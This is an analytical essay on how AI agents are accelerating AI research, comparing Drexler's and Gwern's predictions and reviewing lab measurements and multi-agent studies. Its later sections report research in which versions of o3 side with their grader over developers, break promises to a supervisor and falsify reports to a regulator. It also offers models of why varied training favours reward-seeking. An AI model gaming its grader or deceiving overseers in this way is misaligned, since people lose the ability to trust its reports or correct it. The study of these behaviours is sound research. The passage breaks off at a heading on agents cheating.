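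The public part of the case depends mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks on one scale. Scores since October 2025 have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate dropped to 1.4. METR thought that either Anthropic's earlier models were better than their scores suggested, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors'. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

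METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of it. That figure is AI's share of the increase in the rate of progress, not its share of all research. If the rate rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, which is a little under two-fifths of current progress. Without AI's help, progress would still be running at about 1.2 times the old rate. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although researchers reported "signs of life". Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

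Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, but the public can see only the benchmark analysis and has to trust METR about the rest, including its findings on bottlenecks. METR also didn't publish separate figures for each stage of model training, which would have been the best available test of task-by-task automation because they would show where AI speeds up the work and where people still hold it back.

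The same investigation revealed a gap between Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the private version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, and called an overall factor above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

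Ajeya Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic's threshold requires overall progress to be, or be about to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. The automation of research must also be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version, judged from the public evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Four days later, the company announced that it had, but on the basis of expected progress.

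Google DeepMind reached a different conclusion about itself. A heading in Google's report reads, "There is no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D." According to Decrypt, the lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and the lab attributed Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment. A few weeks later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said self-improvement had played a major part in its Gemini 4 releases, of which Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, counts four in five weeks.

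Google's finding is consistent with AI writing most of its code. If coding takes a third of the time needed to turn an idea into a better model, agents that did it instantly would make the whole process only 1.5 times as fast. OpenAI similarly says of its own figures that, as automation advances, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of researchers' time and become the bottleneck, and that computing power may become a tighter limit too. The differences between the labs may also be real. Anthropic's agents may do more, or Google's research may depend more on large experiments that agents can't speed up.

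### One job under five measures

An invented example shows how weakly the measures are related. A researcher asks an agent to test whether a new mixture of training data improves a model. The agent starts three subagents, and all four run for six hours and write all the code. Halfway through, the researcher notices that they are comparing models of different sizes and tells them to start again. The new mixture turns out to make no difference.

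The job adds 24 agent-hours, or three agent-workdays, to the laboratory's usage. AI wrote all of the code. The task counts as a success because the agents answered the question, although they needed intervention. It is arguable whether the researcher or the agents led the work. The result doesn't improve the next model, but nobody will waste time on that mixture again.

| Quantity | Reported figure | Who measured it | What it leaves out |
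|---|---|---|---|
| Usage | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday at OpenAI, August 2026 | OpenAI | Whether the work was useful |
| Authorship | Over 90% of code contributions at Anthropic, September 2026 | Anthropic | Who decided what the code should do |
| Need for help | About 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind, October 2026 | Google DeepMind | Whether the person corrected a detail or the whole plan |
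| Leadership | 26% of research and development work at Anthropic, August 2026 | Anthropic, using its own models as raters | How much the work mattered |
| Rate of progress | About twice the earlier rate at Anthropic; no significant speed-up at Google DeepMind | METR for Anthropic; Google DeepMind for itself | Which tasks AI did |

### Where the agents' judgement falls short

Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work, which its staff could grade by the standard they expect of one another. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch reported that none of six recent models met that standard on any task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of the standard and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

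The models failed on research tasks mostly because of poor judgement. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Epoch studies AI and does not train leading models, so its tasks differ from those inside a frontier lab. But a scientist who directs research in any subject has to recognise stale ideas, discard poor first attempts and see which results matter.

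Two of Epoch's findings are also relevant to the other measurements. Fable 5.2 and Astra roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index, which Anthropic adapted, but Epoch's staff graded them 17 points apart on real work. An index that misses so large a difference could also overstate or understate how fast one company's models are improving at real work. And if models overrate their own output, Anthropic's use of its own models to rate who led its research is somewhat suspect, though crediting Claude with leadership is not quite the same as preferring its work.

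In October, Epoch published early results from a test of whether agents could invent a method as good as one from human researchers. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compared the agents' methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The test used models that had never seen the paper on the technique. After experiments that took thousands of dollars' worth of computing, the agents' best method achieved 15% of the technique's gains.

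This is far from the 97% that Anthropic's team of Claude agents scored on its supervision problem. Both projects had a measurable target, so that doesn't explain the difference. Epoch compared agents with a published innovation, which had presumably beaten many ideas that came to nothing, while Anthropic compared them with a week's work by two people. Epoch has also tried only one innovation so far, and agents might do better on another.

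Models already compete with people on smaller choices. Anthropic took difficult junctures from real research sessions and tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than the researcher had. The Next Web reports that Claude scored 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. People are more likely to choose badly at difficult junctures, so Claude might not do as well at ordinary ones. Choosing a good next step is also easier than choosing a good project, because the earlier steps have ruled out most of the possibilities.

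### Whether people keep direction

None of these measurements contradicts the prediction that people would keep directing research, and no developer reports letting AI systems set its research goals without review. Even Anthropic's 26% is consistent with it, because Drexler allowed for AI project managers. The figure could in principle reach 100% without contradicting him, as long as people still chose the laboratory's aims and could judge the results.

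One objection is that people keep direction only because agents aren't yet good enough to take it. The evidence so far fits this. Researchers handed over coding and troubleshooting as agents became good at each, but have kept high-level planning, where Epoch's results suggest that models are weak. Claude's share of leadership at Anthropic also rose at roughly the same time as it got better at choosing next steps. If the objection is right, planning will be handed over next, and Drexler mistook a temporary limit of agents for a lasting preference among people.

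Drexler's own explanation, that leaders give up very little by continuing to choose what to study, also fits the evidence. Choosing takes a small part of the total effort, so delegating it would save little time. But choosing well gets harder as the volume of research grows. If a laboratory runs ten times as many experiments with the same number of senior scientists, each scientist has a tenth of the time to consider each result. A leader in that position can lose the ability to choose well while still having the authority to choose.

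As long as agents remain worse than people at setting priorities, both explanations predict that people will keep setting them, so current data can't show which is right. The predictions differ once agents match people. The trend to watch is therefore the share of high-level decisions that people leave to agents, alongside how well agents do against people in blind comparisons of such decisions. Drexler's explanation is right if reviewers who don't know the source come to prefer the agents' research agendas to those of senior scientists, yet people go on setting the agenda for years and still change what the agents propose. If people instead hand over priorities within a few months of reaching that point, as they did with code, the objection is right.

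Laboratories would have to collect this data at several levels, from the next experiment to the aims of the whole organisation, because a single figure for "work led" combines them. They would also need to know how carefully people review agents' proposals. If leaders rejected one proposal in five this year and one in a hundred next year, the proposals might have improved, or the leaders might have stopped reading them. A laboratory could find out which by adding deliberately flawed proposals to the real ones and counting how many its leaders catch.

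## Why developers chose general agents

Drexler expected developers to automate research with many specialised tools, but they have mostly used general models working as agents. How much this counts against his prediction depends on whether general agents did the work better or more cheaply, or whether the companies just wanted to build them.

### Two meanings of "agent"

The independent writer Gwern Branwen made the best-known early case for agents in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). He was responding to Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had proposed that advanced AI could work like Google Maps. Such a tool calculates which action would score best and shows the answer to a person, while an agent makes the same calculation and then acts on it.

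Gwern expected tools to lose to agents, partly because people slow a process down when they have to approve every action. If a person takes up half the time a trading system needs for each decision, faster software can never make the system more than twice as fast. More generally, if people account for a fraction *h* of the time, the speedup is at most 1/*h*. Customers also want the result more than the advice, since a driver with good directions still has to drive.

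He argued that agents would be more intelligent too. Deciding what to look at, how long to compute and which data to collect are all actions, and a system that learns to make these choices well should get better answers with less work. He also gave a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, provided the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. The proof relies on the fact that an agent can always decline to act, so it can do whatever a tool can do.

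Drexler and Gwern meant different things by "agent", so their claims about competition conflict less than they seem to. Drexler wrote that military competition, economic competition and the wish to improve human welfare "do not in themselves call for such agents", referring to agents with "open-ended, self-directed, human-like capabilities". Gwern meant any AI that acts without waiting for approval. That includes a self-driving car, and driving was one of Drexler's examples of a service. Competition could therefore favour systems that act without waiting for approval, as Gwern predicted, but not systems that choose their own aims.

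Drexler and Gwern disagreed about where the pressure would stop. Drexler thought leaders would keep making strategic decisions themselves, because speed matters little in those decisions. Gwern expected agents to gain increasing independence, and pointed to American military drones, where he saw signs that the people in control were coming to approve decisions as a formality.

Neither argument explains why the agents are general. A specialist trained only to tune network settings could also act without approval.

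### Generality became cheap

Drexler had good grounds for expecting specialized systems. When he was writing, researchers had trouble transferring what a system learned in one video game even to similar games. He asked why anyone would expect a compelling advantage in training one system on radically different tasks. That was a reasonable question while each new ability took about as much work to develop as the last, but foundation models made new abilities easier to add.

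Suppose a laboratory wants to automate *N* research tasks. It can train a specialist for each task at a cost of *S*, which comes to *NS* in total. Or it can train one foundation model at a cost of *F* and spend *a* on adapting it to each task, for a total of *F* + *aN*. The totals are equal when

*N* = *F* / (*S* − *a*)

and the general model is cheaper for any larger number of tasks. If adapting it costs as much as training a specialist, it never catches up.

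In an invented example, a foundation model costs $1 billion, adapting it to each task costs $100,000, and building a specialist for each task costs $10 million. The two approaches cost the same at about 101 tasks ($1,000 million / $9.9 million). A laboratory with 20 tasks would spend $200 million on specialists or about $1 billion on the general model. With 1,000 tasks, it would spend $10 billion on specialists or $1.1 billion on the general model. If each specialist cost only $1 million, the break-even point would rise to about 1,100 tasks.

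Running costs can reverse this result, because a large model usually costs more per use than a small one. Let *d* be the extra cost per use and *q* the number of uses per task. The break-even point becomes *F* / (*S* − *a* − *dq*). If the general model costs one cent more per use, its cost advantage disappears at 990 million uses per task. A translation service can reach that volume, but a script that checks one laboratory's training data for duplicates may run only a few thousand times. A general model saves the most on tasks that few people need and that change every few months, and AI research consists largely of such tasks.

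The blog New Savanna (2025), crediting Drexler, counters that demand, costs and efficiency will produce many specialised systems and models of various sizes rather than a single all-knowing agent. This describes high-volume services well. It is also right about sizes, since developers use small models where they can, as Google DeepMind does for most of AlphaEvolve's edits. But a small general model isn't a specialist in Drexler's sense, because it covers the same subjects as a large one, though it is weaker and cheaper.

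The laboratories that are automating research have another advantage that the formula leaves out. They have already paid *F*, because they trained their foundation models to sell. For each research task they only have to compare *a* with *S*, and the general model is the better choice from the first task if it performs about as well as a specialized system. AlphaEvolve met that condition in matrix multiplication, where it improved on methods from a system that Google DeepMind had built for that purpose.

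Developers chose general models over specialists because generality is cheap. This doesn't explain why they chose agents, because a fixed workflow that calls a general model saves just as much.

### What agents lose when they hand work over

A single agent keeps the whole record of a job, while some of that record is lost if another agent takes over partway. Suppose an agent testing a new training method halves the amount of data in each training step to stop a run from crashing, and doesn't report the change. A second agent analysing the results may then credit the new method with an effect of using less data per step. An agent that both runs the experiment and interprets it is less likely to make this mistake.

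In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether such losses outweigh the benefits of teamwork. They compared one agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Every design had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, which the members of a team had to share. In an independent team, the agents worked separately and software joined their answers without checking them. A centralised team had a coordinator that assigned and checked the work, while a decentralised team debated until its members agreed. A hybrid team combined a coordinator with some direct discussion between members.

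The table gives a single agent's average success rate and how much higher or lower the teams' rates were, as a proportion of the single agent's rate.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Single agent | Best team | Worst team reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| WorkBench | Common office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
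| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work, including machine learning | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Across all the benchmarks, the teams did 0.3% worse than single agents on average, but they did much better in some cases and much worse in others. In financial analysis, one agent could read regulatory news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. The coordinator then combined their findings. Making a wall in Minecraft doesn't divide in this way. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and made the wall. In a centralised team, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked an inventory that they could all see, and only the third did useful work.

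Research contains both kinds of work. Trying five mixtures of training data is like the financial analysis, because the trials can run independently. Finding out why a training run keeps failing is more like the Minecraft task, since each test depends on the result of the last. This is a good reason to build an agent that can start subagents but doesn't have to.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to reduce success once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. A single agent that usually succeeds leaves little room for improvement, and coordination still adds overhead. This finding held up better than their others under stricter statistical tests. Teams may still help as models improve, because developers also give better models harder tasks, on which a single agent may again fail most of the time.

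Teams of agents spend much of their work on discussion. Single agents needed 7.2 turns on average and centralised teams needed 27.7. Kim and colleagues fitted the number of turns *T* to the number of agents *n* with the curve *T* = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724, which predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. They also report that single agents achieved about three times as many successes per token as centralised teams. The two designs had almost the same success rate, so this is hard to reconcile with equal token budgets unless the budget left out some of the messages between agents. The success rates are therefore more reliable than the figures for token use.

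One result suggests that hand-offs do not always lose information. Centralised teams failed to use something already established in only 8% of cases, compared with 16% to 25% for single agents. A coordinator that gathers everyone's findings can evidently catch omissions as well as cause them. The experiments were very small by the standards of research, with an average budget of 4,800 tokens, and each result on the two programming benchmarks came from only 20 problems.

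Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a June 2025 account of Claude's Research feature, gives a larger token budget as the main reason to use a team of agents. A lead agent plans the search and divides it among subagents, which together can read much more than one agent could. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, the system did 90.2% better than Opus 4 alone on the company's internal tests. In one test, the team found the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 by dividing up the companies. The single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

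The two studies don't conflict. Anthropic found that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the differences in performance on a public test of web research, and Kim and colleagues held the budget constant. Anthropic's single agents typically used about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its teams about 15 times as many, so a team used nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. The 90.2% figure therefore doesn't show how well one agent would have done with four times the budget. Anthropic itself warned that teams don't suit work that requires a shared context, or most coding, which has fewer separate tasks than research.

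Willison (2025), a programmer who had doubted that such systems were worth the trouble, found the account convincing. He also quoted Anthropic's admission that early versions started 50 subagents for simple queries.

There is no agreed best size for a team of agents. In web development tasks, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, but total token use rose with every agent added. Kim and colleagues thought that teams working on a fixed budget had problems beyond three or four agents.

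None of these experiments tested the teams of specialists that Drexler had in mind, because every member was a general model. The closest was a small trial in which Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker general models. The mixed centralised teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams made up entirely of the stronger model. Separately trained specialists would still have to send one another messages, and might misunderstand whatever fell outside their own fields. The need for hand-offs therefore favours a broadly capable agent when the steps of a job depend closely on one another, though specialists have a better chance when the work divides cleanly, as in the case Drexler described.

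### Agents and fixed workflows

Programmers could also avoid most hand-offs by putting a single general model in a fixed workflow. Kim and colleagues didn't test that option. There is less evidence for preferring agents to workflows than for preferring general models to specialists.

An early comparison favoured the workflow. In 2024, OpenAI published MLE-bench, a set of 75 machine-learning competitions from the website Kaggle, and tested GPT-4o on it in three harnesses. One of them, AIDE, followed a search procedure that its programmers had designed for such competitions: write a solution, run it, then repair or improve one of the solutions so far. GPT-4o earned a medal in 8.7% of the competitions with AIDE, and in 4.4% and 0.8% with the other two harnesses, which left more decisions to the model. GPT-4o was poor at choosing its own steps, so it did better when programmers decided the order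 of the work.

The argument for agents is that research is hard to plan in advance. Anthropic gave this as its reason for not using a fixed sequence of steps in its Research feature, where each discovery changes what is worth looking for next. Gwern made a similar point with examples from statistics. Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for 40 training runs to find the best of four methods. A fixed plan gives each method 10 runs. An adaptive plan might give each method five, drop the two that are clearly worse and divide the other 20 runs between the leaders, for a total of 15 each. The error in each leader's average is then √(10/15) of what it would be under the fixed plan, or about 18% smaller, with the same total number of runs.

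Programmers can write that rule into a workflow, and the AI Scientist's stages contain several like it. An agent has the advantage when something happens that the programmers didn't foresee. If one of the four methods does badly because of a bug, the rule will drop that method, while a good agent might look at the logs and fix the bug.

Models have become better at using this freedom partly through reinforcement learning. Developers have a model attempt a task many times, then score the attempts and adjust its parameters to make the choices in the better attempts more likely. If the score depends on the outcome of a whole job, training can improve decisions such as when to run a test or give up on an approach. In a fixed workflow, programmers have made most of those decisions, so training can improve little except the individual steps.

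An agent's ability to notice and repair its own mistakes matters more as jobs get longer. Suppose a job has 100 steps, and each step carries a 1% chance of a mistake that ruins the job unless it is repaired. An agent that repairs none of these mistakes will succeed about 37% of the time (0.99^100). If it learns to repair nine out of ten, it will succeed about 90% of the time (0.999^100). A company that wants systems to work alone for days therefore has a strong reason to train for this skill.

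Drexler expected reinforcement learning to produce focused components for larger systems. He thought it implausible that reinforcement learning would be the best way to develop both witty conversation and skilful driving in one system. Developers avoided this problem by starting with a foundation model and then training it on many kinds of task. Gwern's view was closer to what developers did, since he had called reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch" but a good way to learn control. His claim that agents would be more intelligent because they learn by acting is only partly right, since much of what today's agents know comes from predicting text rather than acting.

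### What the research benchmarks measured

Benchmarks from 2024 and 2025 show why developers concentrated on long tasks. METR's RE-Bench compared agents with 61 human experts on seven machine-learning engineering problems, such as making a training program run faster. When both had two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the people, but they made poor use of extra time. The people were slightly ahead with eight hours and scored twice as high as the agents with 32.

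PaperBench, which OpenAI published in April 2025, tested agents on reproducing 20 recent machine-learning papers from scratch. The best agent earned 21% of the available marks. On three of the papers, doctoral students in machine learning earned 41% after 48 hours of work, and OpenAI's o1 model earned about 27%. In OpenAI's first tests on MLE-bench, the best combination of model and harness won a medal in about 17% of its competitions.

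These scores are now out of date. One of the RE-Bench problems closely resembles Anthropic's code-speedup test, on which Claude Mythos Preview far surpassed skilled people in April 2026. People have therefore lost the advantage they had at eight hours on this kind of work. Their advantage in finding new methods has lasted longer, as Epoch AI's test showed in October 2026.

Reinforcement learning explains only part of this progress, because developers also trained larger foundation models and wrote better harnesses. But the old benchmarks help explain why developers used fixed procedures before agents. Fixed procedures worked better when models drifted off task after a few hours, and agents became the better choice as models learned to stay on task.

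### Customers

Customers have also pushed developers towards agents. Critics who expect disaster from advanced AI agree with the companies about this. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says developers are trying to make their systems more agent-like because users want it and "it makes business sense".

RAND, a research organisation, modelled the economy from 2025 to 2045 in a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, and an "Agent World", where AI can act independently. In the Agent World, the economy grows 3.8 percentage points faster per year on average and ends up three times as large as in the Tool World. A steady gap of 3.8 points would make it only about twice as large after 20 years, so the higher figure probably reflects a few simulations with extremely fast growth. RAND assumes that somebody solves the problem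 of making agents safe. Its estimate is best read as a rough measure of the economic incentive to build agents in Gwern's sense.

A coding agent such as Codex or Claude Code both earns money for a laboratory and speeds up its research. If an improvement to the agent cost $100 million and only the laboratory's own 2,000 researchers used it, the cost would be $50,000 per user. With a million paying customers as well, it would be about $100 per user. A specialised system for AI research would have few customers other than its maker's competitors, which the maker would least want to help.

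Research also benefits the product. According to the newsletter Turing Post, OpenAI has used GPT-5.6 Sol to speed up the kernels that serve its models to customers. It also had Sol improve a smaller model that drafts text for a larger one to check, which makes answers faster. OpenAI's engineers have started to let general models control low-level details that a specialised programming tool used to settle automatically, because the tool's choices were getting in the way. Speedups like these lower the cost of the product and free chips for experiments.

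Developers therefore have a financial reason to build general agents. But customers pay for coding agents to do the jobs they assign, such as fixing a bug, so developers also have a financial reason to keep those agents obedient.

### Ambition and rivalry

Revenue can't explain why OpenAI first wanted an automated researcher, because the company announced that goal in 2023, well before coding agents became a large business. OpenAI was founded to build artificial general intelligence, and Drexler had allowed for such ambitions. If ambition is the main cause, the developers' choice is weak evidence about whether specialists would have worked.

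There are two reasons to doubt that the laboratories' ambition to build artificial general intelligence fully explains their choice of general agents. First, many customers without that ambition have bought general agents when they could have bought specialised software. Second, the laboratories use narrower methods when those suit the job, which they would do less readily if they valued generality for its own sake. Google, for example, uses a short scheduling rule in its data centres, and Co-Scientist uses AlphaFold.

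Ambition probably mattered more earlier, when companies decided to spend enormous sums on foundation models before anyone knew how much the models would earn. Once those models existed, using them for research was cheap. General agents therefore do have an economic case, but it rests partly on an earlier decision that costs alone might not have justified. No laboratory has spent a comparable sum on a coordinated set of specialist systems, so no one has made the comparison that would be fairest to Drexler.

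Competition strengthens the preference for general models. A specialized model that takes a year to build has to beat the general models available when it is finished, including those of competitors. If it would be 20% better than today's best general model, but next year's general model is 30% better than today's, the work is wasted. Competition also rewards speed, which is how Pachocki explained OpenAI's pursuit of recursive self-improvement. Companies that want to move faster have reason to give agents larger tasks and check fewer of their steps, as Gwern expected.

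### Whether anyone wants open-ended goals

None of these causes gives a laboratory much reason to want an agent with goals of its own. A general model is just as cheap when it works on assigned tasks. An agent can keep the whole record of a job that someone else assigned, and reinforcement learning requires someone to define the score. Whether such training accidentally produces unwanted goals is a separate question.

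Gwern's proof doesn't extend to goals either. Let *V*(*x*) be the value to the customer of a plan *x*. If an agent can choose from every plan that a tool can offer and some others as well, its best plan is at least as good:

max *V*(*x*) over the larger set ≥ max *V*(*x*) over the smaller set

This holds because *V* is the same on both sides. An agent with its own goals chooses the plan that maximises some other quantity, *W*, and that plan may be terrible by *V*. More freedom to act therefore helps a customer as long as the agent works for the customer, but letting the agent choose its own aim isn't guaranteed to help.

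In practice, letting a model choose its aims is also a large step beyond letting it choose its actions. Turing Post points out that a model can write a kernel with considerable autonomy and still need detailed guidance on the research question. Delegating the writing of the kernel also saves far more time than delegating the choice of question would.

Making money is one kind of open-ended goal that people clearly would pay for. In a LessWrong discussion, *Drexler on AI Risk*, a participant worried that competition could lead people to build unsafe systems, and mentioned "maximize portfolio value" as a goal that is easy to specify. The participant thought military goals were harder to specify, but expected a strong incentive to get ahead there too. Drexler had himself imagined a similar system, with full access to the internet and trained to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts.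 He noted that it could profit from a bet on falling prices by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid.

He offered this as an example of what could go wrong, but it is also an exception to his claim that competition creates no demand for such systems. An investor's wish for more money has no natural end, unlike a request to translate a page or repair a program. The investor still sets the goal, so the agent isn't self-directed in the full sense, but almost all of Bostrom's other worries about open-ended goals apply to it. A fund can limit the agent's time, money and methods, and its lawyers would presumably require some limits.

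The equivalent in AI research is an instruction to keep improving the next model. Laboratories compete to improve their models, the work has no end, and each improvement makes the next one more valuable. Drexler was right that competition doesn't require agents that invent their own aims. He gave less attention to the possibility that competitors would have an open-ended aim and would want agents that could pursue it for as long as they had funding.

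## How research agents behave under training and oversight

Two of Drexler's predictions about safety matter more when agents can work for days on a competitor's aims. He expected training to keep systems focused on their tasks, and he expected people to oversee basic research without slowing it down.

He reasoned that abilities a task doesn't need use up resources, so harder optimisation removes more of them, provided the score penalises resource use and side effects. He also reasoned that oversight would not slow research down, because people could guide and monitor it from outside the loop, and that the research results would have no effect on the world until somebody applied them.

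### What o3 did when its grader and its developers disagreed

Reinforcement learning needs a grader, usually a program that scores each attempt at a task. A model can raise its score by doing what its developers intended, or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. The two behaviors look the same whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second behavior reward-seeking. They measured it by training models to believe that the grader rewarded something different from what the developers intended.

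The researchers started with four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one capabilities training run with no safety training. They had a language model write thousands of fictional documents, such as memos, news stories and academic papers. In one set, OpenAI's grader favours single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership favours double ones. In the other set, these preferences are reversed. The researchers trained one copy of o3 on each set and gave both copies the same programming tasks. Quotation marks don't affect whether a program works, so a difference between the copies shows whose preference the model follows.

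The researchers put the preferences into training documents because models often treat a preference stated in a prompt as a test. In one trial that used a prompt, a model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. The documents also had to give the grader and the users conflicting preferences. When the researchers taught a model only what the grader liked, it sometimes inferred that users would like the same thing, so they couldn't tell whose preferences it was trying to satisfy.

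Let *R*₁ be the share of programs with single quotation marks when the grader prefers them, and *R*₂ the share when the leadership prefers them. The measure of reward-seeking is

ln(*R*₁ / (1 − *R*₁)) − ln(*R*₂ / (1 − *R*₂))

which is positive if the model sides with the grader. The logarithms are there because a share that is already close to 0% or 100% can't move much further, however strong the preference.

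Højmark and colleagues repeated this for three choices of coding style and for every pairing of the grader, the users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. This required 36 retrained models for each version of o3. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, the last version sided with the grader more than the first did, whichever party the grader conflicted with. Results for conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed little over the run, so the later versions were not simply more responsive to whatever they had read.

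The researchers then tried the method on honesty. In one task, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but it can finish the job only by breaking the promise. A late version of o3 broke it 87% of the time after learning from documents that the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership wants honesty. When the documents reversed those preferences, it broke the promise 9% of the time. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time, respectively. Changing the belief multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 68 for the late version and about 2 for the early one. A second test, on falsifying reports to a regulator, gave a similar result.

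The late version's rate was already close to 87% before it had read any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewards completion changed its behaviour very little, presumably because it already behaved as if that were true. It nearly stopped lying when it learned that the grader rewards honesty.

The evidence comes from one training run of a model now several generations old, and these versions never had the safety training OpenAI gives the models it releases. The tasks were mostly short. The increase was smaller and less certain on the more realistic programming exercises, which are the closest of the main tests to research work. Højmark and colleagues don't know why. The model may have recalled the documents less often in those settings, or there may have been less reward-seeking to find.

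### Drexler on reward

In section 18 of his report, Drexler argued against treating reinforcement learning systems as agents that seek reward. He distinguished the developers, the training system and the agent it produces. The training system runs agents, records their scores and adjusts them, and it gains nothing when an agent scores well. He wrote that rewards guide the agents' training and "are not sources of value" for them. His example was a DeepMind project that trained agents on several Atari games. The researchers couldn't add up scores from different games as if they all measured the same good, and had to keep rescaling them so that each game taught the agent something.

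His point about the training system still holds, since nothing in Højmark and colleagues' results suggests that the software that gives out rewards wants them. His point about the agents is harder to defend for the later versions of o3. New beliefs about the grader affected their use of quotation marks more than new beliefs about users did, which should not have happened if reward had only shaped their habits.

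Højmark and colleagues review related signs that Anthropic found inside its own models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader even though neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model's training reward fell, so that representation had been helping it earn reward.

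Drexler claimed only that reinforcement learning systems "need not conform" to the picture of a reward-seeker, which is true. But reward-seeking grew as a leading developer trained its model harder on tasks with checkable answers, and a reader of section 18 would not have expected that.

### Why varied training could favour reward-seeking

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) offers a mathematical framework for how traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

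A separate group at Cambridge, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, arrived at an equation that biologists have long used for evolution, the Price equation. In its simplest form it is

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is 1 for an attempt that shows some trait and 0 for one that doesn't, so its average, *z̄*, is the share of attempts that show the trait. A training step multiplies an attempt's probability by *w*, whose average is *w̄*. A trait spreads if it tends to occur in the attempts that training favours, whether or not it helped them succeed.

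Suppose a model speculates about its grader in 20% of attempts. Those attempts succeed 60% of the time and the others 50%, and each training step makes successful attempts 1.1 times as likely before the probabilities are rescaled. After one step the share rises from 20% to about 20.15%, too small a change to notice. If the success rates stay the same, it reaches about 62% after 200 steps. Soubki and colleagues found that their equation's estimates closely matched what happened in the language models they trained.

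The effect of variety needs one more step. Let there be *K* kinds of environment and *N* attempts in total. Each environment has its own trick for scoring well, which the model tries in a share *s* of attempts there. A general strategy, working out what the grader wants, works everywhere, and the model tries it in a share *g* of attempts. If both succeed equally often, training reinforces the general strategy on about *gN* occasions and each trick on about *sN*/*K*. The general strategy gets more reinforcement than any one trick when

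*K* > *s* / *g*

With *s* at 10% and *g* at 0.1%, that happens when there are more than 100 kinds of environment. *N* has dropped out, so in this simplified version the result depends on the variety of training, not the amount. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, has a similar boundary. Reward-seeking can also start out rarer there and still win if training is varied enough, and the boundary is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot.

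In his AI-services account, Drexler expected developers to train each system for one job, and such a system would mostly learn tricks specific to that job. A general agent trained in thousands of environments gets far more practice at what those environments share, including dealing with a grader. Drexler's prediction about training may therefore have depended on his prediction that components would be specialised, which developers have already undermined by choosing general models.

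The argument is incomplete because following instructions also earns reward in almost every environment, so varied training should strengthen that habit too. Training favors reward-seeking over following instructions only where the grader rewards something other than what the instructions ask for. How often that happens depends on how well developers write their graders, so a formula about variety can't predict it.

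### How often agents cheat

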